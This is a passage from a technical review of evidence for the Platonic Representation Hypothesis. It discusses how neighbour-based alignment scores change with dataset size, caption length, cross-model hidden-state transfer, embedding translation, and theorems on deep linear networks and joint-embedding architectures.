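However, the spanning tree is partly local, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore as local as those in the original score. The paper's stronger evidence comes from adding to both measures a penalty for links whose lengths differ between models. As the penalty became stricter, both scores fell and their trends flattened. The penalty is severe even at the middle of its three settings, where a shared link whose lengths differ by 10 percent counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. The results show that precise distances differ between models, but they do not rule out rough agreement.

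### More items and closer neighbours

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models could then agree on the neighbours without representing finer details the same way. For a photograph of a car, the neighbours in both models might be the few other vehicles in the set. In a set of millions, the neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make of car for a language model.

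Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items and adding others that could count as neighbours. They used a DINOv2 vision model and an OpenLLaMA language model and removed near-duplicates. As the number of items grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

Scores between models of the same modality fell much less as the set grew. Pairs such as two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, or two DINOv2 models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Adding items therefore does not inevitably cause the fall seen between vision and language models. That fall also occurred with other vision and language models, with the best layers chosen again at each set size, and with new captions averaging 478 words.

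When k was kept at 1 percent of the items, the score between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew. Both results can arise in an idealized example where two models sort items into the same 100 equally sized categories but arrange the items within each category independently. With 1,000 items, each category has ten, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are roughly the rest of its category and the score is close to 1. With a million items, each category has 10,000. Each model's ten nearest neighbours are then an independent draw from the same 10,000, and the score falls to 0.001. With k = 10,000, the score would still be close to 1.

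In the original experiment, k = 10 was about 1 percent of the items, so the score mostly measured this kind of coarse agreement. Consistent with this, the trend with language ability disappeared at k = 10 with a million items, but returned when k was 1 percent of the set.

Koepke and colleagues apply the same argument to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues also used about 1,000 items, with k between 10 and 100, so each neighbourhood contained 1 to 10 percent of the set. The agreement that survived calibration is local in that it concerns each input's nearest neighbours, but those neighbours are not very near. Koepke and colleagues think the neighbour score and CKA both detect the same coarse overlap. This doesn't explain why only the neighbour score keeps a strong trend after calibration, but the threshold problem that Shi and colleagues describe might.

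Because the neighbour score depends on the number of items, some researchers prefer other measures. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses the information imbalance, which measures how highly each input's nearest neighbour in one model ranks in the other. A neighbour that ranks 50th out of a million counts as close agreement, but it would add nothing to the neighbour score at k = 10 because it is outside the top ten.

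### Newer language models

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicted that alignment would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 19 language models from that paper and 36 newer ones, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the paper's original 1,024 items. They fitted a line relating alignment to benchmark scores for the older models, then checked how well it predicted the newer models' alignment.

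R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions less accurate than simply guessing the newer models' average. It was 0.49 for a test of predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for one of common sense. On four tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models that did better on these tests than the best older model were generally no better aligned with DINOv2.

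The line failed even for newer models that had not been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, so such training does not fully explain the failure. Many of the newer models had received it, and it might have moved their representations away from those of vision models. CKA and RSA, which ranks pairs of inputs by distance, gave negative values on all six benchmarks after calibration.

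A more serious objection is that every comparison in this test used the DINOv2 family of vision models. If language models were approaching a shared representation that DINOv2 had not reached, their alignment with DINOv2 would level off at a limit set by DINOv2's errors. Alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but these models share a training method. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave improving the language and vision models together to future work.

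Two results weaken the objection. Balestriero and LeCun trained a small text model that aligned better with DINOv2 than a far larger language model did, so the larger model had not reached a limit set by DINOv2. The score also fell with millions of items when the test used other vision models, including CLIP, so the fall doesn't depend on DINOv2. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also includes other vision models, DINOv3 and MAE, but it uses 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so it too measures mainly coarse agreement.

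### Missing information or different organization?

Vision and language models may represent the same scene differently because captions leave out some of what the pictures show, or because the models have the same information but arrange it differently. Suppose each caption gives both the make of a car and the direction it faces. A vision model might give more weight to direction and a language model more weight to make. For a hatchback facing left, the vision model's nearest neighbour could be a van of another make facing left, and the language model's could be the same hatchback facing right. A linear map that rescaled the two features would remove this difference, but longer captions would not.

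Missing information clearly lowers the measured alignment between vision and language models. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) compared video and language models using either one caption or ten for each video. On average, the alignment score with ten captions was 1.6 times the score with one, minus a small constant. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) averaged a language model's representations of several captions for the same photograph. Each added caption, up to about ten, made it easier to predict the language representations from the vision model. A control with randomly matched images and captions showed that averaging alone didn't produce the gain.

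Koepke and colleagues tested whether better captions would close the gap entirely by having a Gemini model describe ImageNet photographs at lengths from under 15 words to over 1,000. Alignment between vision and language rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They used the agreement between good vision models as a ceiling. Alignment between vision and language reached 83 to 92 percent of that ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent with RSA.

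CKA is higher because it depends heavily on the strongest directions. In one pair of models, the three strongest directions made up 80 percent of the weight in CKA. The rank correlation between the two models' distances was 0.75 with only these three directions, and it fell to 0.55 when the researchers added all the weaker ones. The weaker directions were not just noise, since adding them hardly reduced the agreement between two vision models or between two language models.

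Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is in how the representations are organized and is largest in fine detail, but some of their results fit the second claim poorly. When they compared only photographs within the same ImageNet class, RSA reached 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling, well above the figure for all photographs together. Almost all pairs in the full comparison come from different classes, and many are nearly the same distance apart, so weak directions determine their ranking. The largest disagreement may therefore be in how these distant pairs are ranked, which Huh and colleagues considered unimportant.

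The levelling off also doesn't prove that the long captions contain all the relevant information. Even 1,000 words can't specify every texture and contour, and the captions include only what Gemini detected. Language models arrange the long captions in very similar ways, but they would do so even if the captions all omitted the same details. Koepke and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a model can reconstruct an image from a text description without loss.

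The captions also matter for the other re-measurement, by Gröger and colleagues. They used the original captions of the Wikipedia pictures, so missing information limited the agreement they could find. RSA between vision and language on these pictures was 0.48 with the shortest Gemini captions and 0.64 with longer ones, and alignment with the original captions was lower than with either.

### Shared attributes and linear structure

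*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) describes how networks could share information but organize it differently. In its model, each input has a short list of attributes, such as "red" or "vehicle", which is the same for every network. Each network assigns a direction to each attribute. It represents an input as the sum of the directions for that input's attributes, each multiplied by a strength, plus noise. The directions, strengths and noise differ between networks.

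If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. Inputs that share many attributes are then close together in every network, but the exact distances vary with the strengths. This would explain why networks agree more on neighbours than on distances, a question that Gröger and colleagues left open.

The guarantee is only approximate. Suppose all strengths are equal, and noise and imperfectly perpendicular directions can change an inner product by at most 0.1. Two inputs that share half their attributes must then have an inner product of at least 0.4, and two inputs with an inner product of at least 0.4 must share at least 30 percent of their attributes. But a pair that shares 40 percent of its attributes could have an inner product above 0.4 in one network and below 0.4 in another. The theorem predicts agreement on coarse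 neighbourhoods and is consistent with the disagreement over close neighbours that Koepke and colleagues found.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the model on 30 sets of representations of photographs and captions. They estimated the attributes with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. At k = 10, with samples of 1,000 items, the estimated attributes usually gave higher neighbour scores than the original activations, especially between vision and language. At k = 100, they consistently gave lower scores. The improvement is therefore limited to roughly the closest 1 percent of a small sample, and it depends on the autoencoders having found the right attributes.

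Subtracting each network's average representation and rescaling the vectors to length 1 also raised the alignment for every pair of models. Bangachev and colleagues regard the average as part of a bias that comes from a network's architecture and training. They include approximation error in this bias but don't measure it separately. Subtracting an average doesn't change the straight-line distances between vectors, so the improvement comes from rescaling the vectors after the subtraction has changed the angles between them.

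They also question whether width inflates CKA merely by chance, since real representations are far from random. In their data, wider models had attribute directions that were closer to perpendicular, which would make the models really more alike. This may well be true, but wider networks could also have higher chance scores, so calibration is still needed. Gröger's shuffling uses the real representations, and the threshold still rose with width.

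The last part of the model, noise, should be smaller for inputs that a network has seen often. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on common English words, comparing language models with models built to represent text as vectors. Alignment was lower for rarer words, and the drop was roughly proportional to one divided by the square root of a word's frequency, which is the rate at which estimation error usually shrinks as a sample grows. The pattern remained when they used only nouns, or only words that every model treats as a single token. Some of the misalignment on rare words probably comes from too little data, so more text could reduce it without changing the networks' design.

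## Language models that use each other's internal states

A similarity score compares two sets of activations but doesn't test whether either network could use the other's. Model stitching tests this by connecting the networks with a joining layer, but if that layer is trained on the task, it can succeed even when the representations are very different. A stricter test fits the joining layer without using the task, then checks whether the receiving network still behaves correctly.

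### Replacing Germany with France

A language model given the text "The capital of Germany is" continues with "Berlin". Each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. In *Plato’s Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state that one model (the donor) computed at "France", transformed it, and put it in place of the state that another model (the recipient) had computed at "Germany". With nothing else changed, the recipient continued with "Paris".

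Cheng and colleagues chose this state because of earlier work on how language models recall facts. Early and middle layers build up a state at the last token of the subject, and later layers use it as a key to look up the answer in the model's weights. Their experiment replaced only the key, so the recipient's later layers still did the lookup.

If z is the donor's state, and μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient, the recipient receives

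μ_B + sR(z − μ_A).

Here R is the Procrustes rotation that best aligns the two models' states on a set of training facts, and s is the overall spread of the recipient's states divided by that of the donor's. Both are calculated directly from fewer than 5,000 facts, without gradient descent.

A rotation between two layers of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as an unrestricted linear map, and could easily fit chance patterns in the training facts. Cheng and colleagues therefore split the facts so that no subject appeared in both the training and test sets.

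The experiment used 12 base models, which are models not further trained to follow instructions, from eight families and with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. Transfer accuracy was the share of swaps that made the recipient give the donor's answer. Across 20 donor-recipient pairs, its median was 41 percent, with a range of 34 to 46 percent. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent.

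Even when Cheng and colleagues inserted the recipient model's own state for "France", the median accuracy was only 55 percent. One possible reason is that the states for later words in the sentence already contain information about Germany by the layer where the swap happens. The table compares the two kinds of swap for six of the pairs.

| Donor and recipient | Recipient's own state | Donor's rotated state | Ratio |
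| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 43% | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-27B | 51% | 45% | 0.88 |
| GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 46% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B | 44% | 34% | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 38% | 0.60 |

The median ratio over all 20 pairs is 0.73. The five pairs within the Qwen family have ratios of 0.60 to 0.69, lower than most pairs from different families, so models from the same family did not always exchange states more successfully.

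### Why more flexible maps rarely did better

Cheng and colleagues also tried other maps and counted the pairs for which each was significantly better or worse than their rotation.

| Map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large weights), rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening (giving all directions equal variance) | 2 | 13 | 5 |
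| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Same rotation, with the scale that minimizes squared error | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The row with the least-squares scale is informative because only the scale differs from the original map. If X and Y hold the centred states of the donor and recipient, with one row per fact, the scale that minimizes squared error is cs, where

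c = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

This number is at most 1, and it falls as the fit gets worse. If c is 0.6, the least-squares map puts the transferred states only 60 percent as far from the average as the recipient's own states usually are. That lowers the expected error, but it gives the recipient a weaker representation of "France" that is closer to an average subject. Ridge regression also shrinks its predictions, and restoring their spread reduced the number of pairs where it did worse from 11 to 3. So the map that best predicts the recipient's states isn't necessarily the one that works best in the recipient.

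The true relation between two models' states is probably not an exact rotation, in which case the class of rotations is misspecified. A larger class of maps would have a smaller approximation error, but with fewer than 5,000 facts it could easily have a larger estimation error. Rescaled ridge regression did slightly better than rotations in four pairs, which suggests that rotations miss part of the relation.

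### Chains of models and facts that a model fails to recall

Rotating from model A to model B and then from B to C retained a median 99 percent of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. The chain could have failed even if each rotation worked well alone, because A and B might have shared one set of directions while B and C shared another. The result suggests that all the models in a chain largely share the directions that matter for these facts. Chaining rotations through one central model could therefore connect all 12 models with 11 rotations, instead of a separate rotation for each of the 66 pairs.

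Cheng and colleagues also fitted rotations using only the 256 strongest principal components of each model's states, and these kept a median of 74 percent of the full accuracy. Most of the usable information therefore lies in a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, though the weaker directions also contribute.

Cheng and colleagues also tested what they call dark memories, facts that a recipient stores but fails to recall when asked normally. A rotated donor state led the recipient to the right answer for 18 percent of them. According to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026), control methods recovered at most 1.1 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the key is poor, even when the weights contain the fact. That explanation requires the answer to come from the recipient's weights, but part of the recovery could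 come from the donor's knowledge if its state for a subject already contained some information about the answer.

### What the experiment leaves out

The main test used only facts that both models could recall, so it measures how well one model can use the other's state for a fact they both know. It doesn't measure how much knowledge the models share. Cheng and colleagues used separate validation facts to choose the layers in each pair of models that gave the best transfer. The reported accuracy is therefore a fair estimate for those layers, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the network.

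Factual recall may also be an easy case, because most of the relevant information sits in one state at one word, whereas a long argument or a piece of code depends on many states at once. There is some evidence of transfer outside factual recall. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al.) used a linear map to connect steering vectors in different language models. A steering vector represents a concept, and researchers can use it to control a model's behaviour.

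All 12 models were transformers that predict text, and they probably learned from much of the same web data. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a shared world from the effects of shared architecture or training data.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to examples

Cheng and colleagues had to fit a map for each pair of models. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) avoided this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. An input's relative representation is the list of cosine similarities between its vector and each anchor's vector. Rotating or rescaling a network's representations leaves these similarities unchanged, so two networks that differ only in those ways produce the same list for the same input.

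Suppose the anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input lies at (0.6, 0.8). The input's relative representation, which lists its cosine similarities to the anchors, is also (0.6, 0.8). A second network might rotate all these points 90 degrees counterclockwise and double their distance from the origin, which moves the anchors to (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the input to (−1.6, 1.2). The cosine similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8.

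Moschella and colleagues tested the method on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. They compared about 20,000 words using 300 random anchors. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 is perfect. The two sets agreed less about which other words were close to it. The Jaccard similarity of the neighbourhoods was 0.34 and 0.39, or roughly five shared neighbours out of ten.

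If two encoders' relative representations match, a classifier trained on one encoder's representations should work on the other's without further training. The table gives text classifiers' scores out of 100. In the last two rows, the classifier was trained on English reviews and tested on reviews in another language, with translated reviews as anchors.

| Task | Original encoder, relative | New encoder, relative | New encoder, ordinary activations |
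| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of question | 88 | 76 | 21 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97 | 80 | 7 |
| Star rating of a review | 49 | 33 | 19 |
| Positive or negative review, English to Spanish | 90 | 83 | 44 |
| Positive or negative review, English to Japanese | 90 | 66 | 49 |

Ordinary activations are a weak comparison because the coordinates of two separately trained networks are not expected to correspond. The loss relative to the original encoder is more informative. It was largest for ImageNet classifiers, which scored 73 to 82 with their own encoders and 31 to 62 with other encoders. Moschella and colleagues' central assumption that training differences preserve angles is therefore only approximately true for these networks. Some of the loss may also come from the choice of anchors and similarity measure. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened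 Inner Products* (2026) replaces the random anchors with learned combinations of data points, and the cosine with a whitened inner product, which can also remove the effect of stretching.

### Translation without matching examples

All these methods need some inputs that both networks have represented. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. They trained a system called vec2vec to translate between two encoders' embeddings, using a million passages embedded by one encoder and a million different passages embedded by the other.

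This can work only if each point can be identified from the shape of the whole arrangement. It would fail in the world of rain and sun described earlier, because swapping the two events leaves the distance between them unchanged. But if three events are separated by distances of 1, 2 and 2.5, only one way of matching them to another network's triangle preserves those distances. With real embeddings, the two collections also contain different passages, so vec2vec has to rely on the overall shape of each collection.

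The system uses small networks to translate each encoder's embeddings into a shared space, and from there into either encoder's space. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translators learn to produce vectors that the discriminators misclassify. Training also penalizes the translators if translating a vector into the other encoder's space and back changes it, or if translation changes the inner products between passages' embeddings. In Jha and colleagues' test on one pair of encoders, removing either penalty, or the discriminators in the shared space, reduced accuracy to zero.

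They then measured how often the nearest candidate to a translated vector was the target encoder's embedding of the same passage. Three of their encoders are built on the same language model, BERT, and passages matched almost perfectly between these three even without translation. The table therefore includes only pairs built on different language models, except in the last row.

| Test passages | Candidates | Correct passage ranked first |
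| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia, to or from CLIP's text encoder | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The Wikipedia results are notable because the system never received a matched pair. The weaker results on medical records suggest that the learned translation is partly specific to the kind of text the system trained on. Translation to CLIP worked for some encoders and failed for others. With translated captions from one text encoder, the right photograph ranked in the top 16 of 5,000 in 23 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for CLIP itself and about 0.3 percent by chance.

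Training was also unstable. With encoders built on different language models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 percent accuracy within a fixed training time, and the main results come from the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) introduced a more reliable method that uses almost pure rotations. It groups each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters and matches them across encoders by comparing the similarities between clusters within each encoder. The matched cluster centres then act as anchors for relative representations, which are used to find approximate pairs of passages. The method then fits a rotation to these pairs and refines it repeatedly.

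Dar's method ranked the correct passage first 96 to 100 percent of the time for all 20 encoder combinations. Each run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. Most of vec2vec's instability therefore came from its training procedure, and the encoders arrange passages similarly enough for a near-rotation to match them.

But the translated vectors differed from the true ones. With each encoder's average subtracted, the mean cosine between a translated vector and its target was 0.49 to 0.71, an angle of roughly 45 to 60 degrees. That is close enough to identify a passage because most other passages are even further away. As with the word vectors, matching can be perfect even when the details differ substantially.

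### Similarity on problems that models fail

*Plato's Key* averages over facts that both models know. *Convergence Without Understanding*, from May 2026, compares models on problems they solve and problems they don't. It uses 14 instruction-trained language models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. A problem counts as hard if at most four models solved it, and as easy if at least ten did.

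Models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones, the opposite of what we might expect if models become alike by getting closer to the truth. Mean CKA was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, and the nearest-neighbour scores were 0.645 and 0.584. A separate test with two models of about 70 billion parameters gave almost the same gap in CKA. Pairs of models were also more similar on problems where both were wrong (0.959) than where both were right (0.897).

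The gap varied by category. It was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but acknowledges that this explanation came after the results.

Each group has only about 200 problems, so much of the raw CKA could be due to chance. But the gap also appears in the nearest-neighbour score, which would be about 0.025 by chance.

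*Convergence Without Understanding* proposes that attention explains the pattern. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The paper measures how spread out the weights are by their entropy, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and log 4, or about 1.39, when it is spread evenly over four. In the six models tested, entropy was higher on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48. A model that spreads its attention evenly takes a plain average of its input, and two models that both do this would have similar representations even if they had learned different things.

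This is plausible, but the researchers didn't alter the attention and check whether similarity changed. Prompt length might also contribute, since the maximum entropy grows with the number of tokens. Attention spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0, compared with 4.6 over 100 tokens.

The models' similarity also depended on the layer. The researchers split each network at the first layer where a probe, a simple classifier, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The researchers concluded that models take in problems similarly but produce answers differently. However, another analysis in the paper found a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop must depend on how the layers were chosen and matched.

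### Does the shared information affect the answer?

The researchers also used the probes to test whether models use what they share. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers then removed the directions the probes relied on. This changed only 1.5 percent of answers on problems that every model had solved, but there were just five such problems. On a larger set that at least ten models had solved, it changed 5.5 percent.

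*Convergence Without Understanding* concludes that models share information about correctness but hardly use it to produce answers. The evidence for sharing is weak, since the result is only about three percentage points above guessing. The low rate of changed answers is less surprising than it seems, because a signal can predict whether a model will be right without containing the answer or affecting it.

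Cheng and colleagues ran a more direct test on different information, replacing the state that identifies the subject of a question. The answer changed to match the replacement in 41 percent of cases, so at least some shared information affects what models answer. The two papers are compatible if models build similar descriptions of a subject in their early and middle layers and process them differently in later layers.

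### Is the hypothesis now validated?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026), which appeared two days after *Plato's Key*, argues that *Plato's Key* shows networks converging on "the same neurons", whatever their data, training method or modality. Trask suggests that companies may be spending billions to recreate 99.99 percent of what earlier models contained. In Trask's view, the consequences would include much cheaper training, a plateau in AI capabilities and less danger from AI that improves itself.

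Cheng and colleagues did not find matching neurons. Two models can arrange inputs in the same way without sharing any unit, because a rotation generally mixes each coordinate with all the others. The experiment moved the state for a single word, not a part of the network that computes it. The donor's states worked about three quarters as well as the recipient's own on facts selected because both models knew them, and none of the experiment's results corresponds to 99.99 percent.

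The claim about modality goes further beyond the evidence, because *Plato's Key* compared only language models. Balestriero and LeCun used a single rotation to connect separately trained image and text encoders well enough to caption photographs, but this depended on how the encoders learned. Next-token prediction needed 42 times as many samples as training on different descriptions of the same scene to reach the same alignment with vision models.

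*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models can be most alike on problems they get wrong. This is another difficulty for Trask, although the paper acknowledges that it doesn't refute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Trask's prediction that researchers will be able to locate concepts inside networks has better support. If rotations can map many models onto a common set of directions, a finding about how one model represents a subject could apply to others. *Convergence Without Understanding* predicts that such findings will carry over for the layers that process the input, but not for those that produce the answer.

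In the argument for a plateau, self-improving AI is like an oil rig, which can become more efficient but can't increase the supply of oil. Agreement between models doesn't measure how much is left to learn, because models that learned the same capital cities from similar text would agree about them either way. The main test in *Plato's Key* also excluded every fact that only one of the two models could recall.

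## Theorems that guarantee a shared representation, and their conditions

Experiments can show that particular networks have similar representations, but not that all networks of the same kind must have them. Two theorems guarantee a shared representation in idealized settings. The first covers networks that compute linear functions, where the agreement comes from the training algorithm. The second covers networks that learn to give related inputs similar vectors, where the agreement comes from which inputs count as related.

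### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear rule in between. However many layers it has, it can compute only linear functions. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study such a network placed between two fixed parts:

f(x) = M_out W_D … W₂ W₁ M_in x.

Training adjusts only the weight matrices W₁ to W_D. The invertible matrices M_in and M_out stand for the rest of a larger network. The target is y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise that doesn't depend on x. The network receives Zx instead of x, where Z is another invertible matrix. Different choices of Z are a simple model of different views of the same thing, such as a picture and its caption.

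The theorem compares two of these networks, which can differ in width, depth, fixed parts and Z, as long as no layer is narrower than the rank of V. If both networks are at a global minimum of an objective that includes the side effects of stochastic gradient descent, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and overall scale. Linear CKA between any two of these layers is then 1.

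### What stochastic gradient descent contributes

The ordinary loss does not favour matching representations. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and each target equals its input plus noise of the same variance. A network with one hidden layer can represent the inputs as (ax₁, bx₂) and then divide by a and b to get the output. Every nonzero choice of a and b gives the same output and loss. The hidden layer preserves the relative distances between inputs only if a and b have the same magnitude, so almost all the best fits distort those distances.

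Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights in steps of finite size, each based on a few examples. Earlier work showed that, for a small learning rate η, this is roughly equivalent to minimizing

average loss + η × average ‖∇ℓ‖²,

up to a constant factor in the second term, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the examples in one step. At the best fit these gradients average to zero, but the individual gradients do not vanish, because each noisy target pulls the weights slightly its own way. Among weights that fit equally well, the extra term favours those with the weakest pulls.

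In the example, the average squared gradient is proportional to a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b², which is smallest at a = b = 1. If a second network receives x₁ multiplied by 10, the expression becomes a² + b² + 50.5(1/a² + 1/b²), and the minimum moves to a = b ≈ 2.7. The second network's hidden representation is larger but has the same arrangement, despite the stretched input.

### How the proof works

The general proof uses the same freedom to insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers, which leaves the output unchanged but alters the gradients. At the minimum of the extra term, no such insertion can make the gradients smaller, so the gradients of neighbouring layers must satisfy a balance condition.

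A layer's gradient is the product of the activations coming into it and an error signal coming back from the output. At the best fit, the error signal depends only on the noise. Since the noise is independent of the input, the average of the squared product splits into a product of averages, and the balance condition becomes

E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[ggᵀ],

where h is the hidden layer's activations and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The hidden layer must therefore vary most in the directions to which the loss is most sensitive.

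The weights must also multiply to the right linear function. Together the two requirements determine h. Let Σ_x and Σ_ε be the covariance matrices of the inputs and the noise, and let Λ and E be the singular values and right singular vectors of √Σ_ε V √Σ_x. Then, up to scale,

h = R √Λ E Σ_x^(−1/2) x,

where R is a rotation. Neither the fixed parts, nor Z, nor the number of the layer appears in this formula, so all hidden layers of all such networks share one arrangement.

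Ziyin and Chuang point out that none of the three reasons for convergence given by Huh and colleagues explains this result. All the candidate solutions compute the same function, so they are equally capable and equally simple, and there is only one task. The training algorithm alone selects the shared representation. However, the proof describes the minima of an approximate objective and doesn't show that training reaches them. It also implies that all the hidden layers within one network are alike, because the middle layers only rotate their input. Real networks are far from this, since Kornblith and colleagues could tell their layers apart by similarity.

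### What breaks the guarantee

Weight decay can replace the balance between gradients with a balance between weights. In the example, the network that receives 10x₁ would then settle at a = √10 and b = 1, so its hidden layer would be stretched. Changing the targets also stops the networks' representations from matching. Ziyin and Chuang find this surprising because the same kind of change to the inputs does not affect the match.

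The table shows what happens to the second network's hidden layer in the example. The stretch is a divided by b, and the first network always has a stretch of 1.

| Second network | Stretch | Linear CKA with the first network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receives 10x₁, trained with the gradient term | 1 | 1 |
| Receives 10x₁, trained with slight weight decay instead | 3.2 | 0.77 |
| Must predict 10 times the first target, trained with the gradient term | 10 | 0.71 |

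Training in infinitely small steps removes the gradient term. A certain difference between the weights of neighbouring layers then stays constant during training, so the final representation depends on the random starting weights. The representations also fail to match if a network gets stuck at a saddle point, where it has learned only part of V, or if each network's data contain predictive features that the other's lack. The shared solution may also lie where the loss curves so sharply that training with ordinary step sizes can't settle there.

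### When the model class is misspecified

The proof also needs the residual, the prediction minus the target, to be independent of the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that this fails for general targets, and it also fails for the parabola. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best linear fit to x² is x − 1/6. The residual is then x − 1/6 − x², which varies with x from 1/12 in the middle of the interval to −1/6 at both ends.

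This invalidates the step that replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. The average of the squared residual times c² is 11/7 times the product of the separate averages, or 57 percent larger. If the targets also contain independent noise with variance 0.1, which is 18 times the approximation error, the discrepancy falls to 3 percent.

Approximation error thus removes the guarantee, but misspecified networks can still learn matching representations. With a single input, every hidden layer of a linear network places the data along one line in proportion to c, so any two of these networks match perfectly.

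With two inputs, the representations can stop matching exactly, though they differ only slightly in this case. Suppose we add a second input with the same distribution as c, whose target is the input itself plus noise of variance 1/180, equal to the approximation error on the parabola. If one network receives both inputs unchanged and another receives the first input multiplied by 10, minimizing the average squared gradient leaves the first network's hidden layer unstretched and stretches the second's by 5 percent. Linear CKA between them is 0.999. In the table above, slight weight decay made the representations differ far more, even with no approximation error.

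Experiments also suggest that representations can align outside the conditions the proof covers. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, trained pairs of linear networks on labels produced by a ReLU network, which no linear network can reproduce exactly. The pairs aligned when weight decay was small but not when it was large. They also trained two six-layer networks on MNIST digits, one of them on images scrambled by a random matrix, and found near-perfect alignment between every pair of layers, both for linear networks and for networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function.

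In each of these tests, both networks belonged to the same model class. The theorem and the tests therefore don't show what happens when a linear network is compared with a step function, or when two other classes have different best approximations.

### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, such as two captions of one photograph. It gives each item a vector and learns to predict one item's vector from the other's, without reconstructing words or pixels. The prediction would be trivial if every item had the same vector, so training includes a term or constraint that prevents this.

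Balestriero and LeCun prove their result for the version in which the loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors in a positive pair and the constraint is whitening. Whitening requires each of the k coordinates to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states that can all be told apart in every modality. Networks trained separately on any number of modalities then learn the same vectors up to rotation, if positive pairs join the same states equally often in each modality and the training objective has only one solution up to rotation.

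The proof relies on each observation identifying its state. An encoder for pictures and an encoder for captions are then both functions of the state, and the loss depends only on which function each one computes. Both networks are therefore solving the same problem, so if it has only one solution, they must learn the same function.

Huh and colleagues' argument about rain and sun also assumed one-to-one observation, but it required vectors that could reproduce the whole table of co-occurrences. The JEPA theorem holds even when the vectors have too few coordinates to do that, because both networks then drop the same weaker patterns. But the theorem assumes that each encoder can compute any function of its input, so it doesn't cover approximation error due to a network's design.

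### The spectral gap

Whether the solution is unique depends on how the positive pairs connect the states. The table shows an example with three equally common scenes, giving the probability of the second item's scene given the first item's scene.

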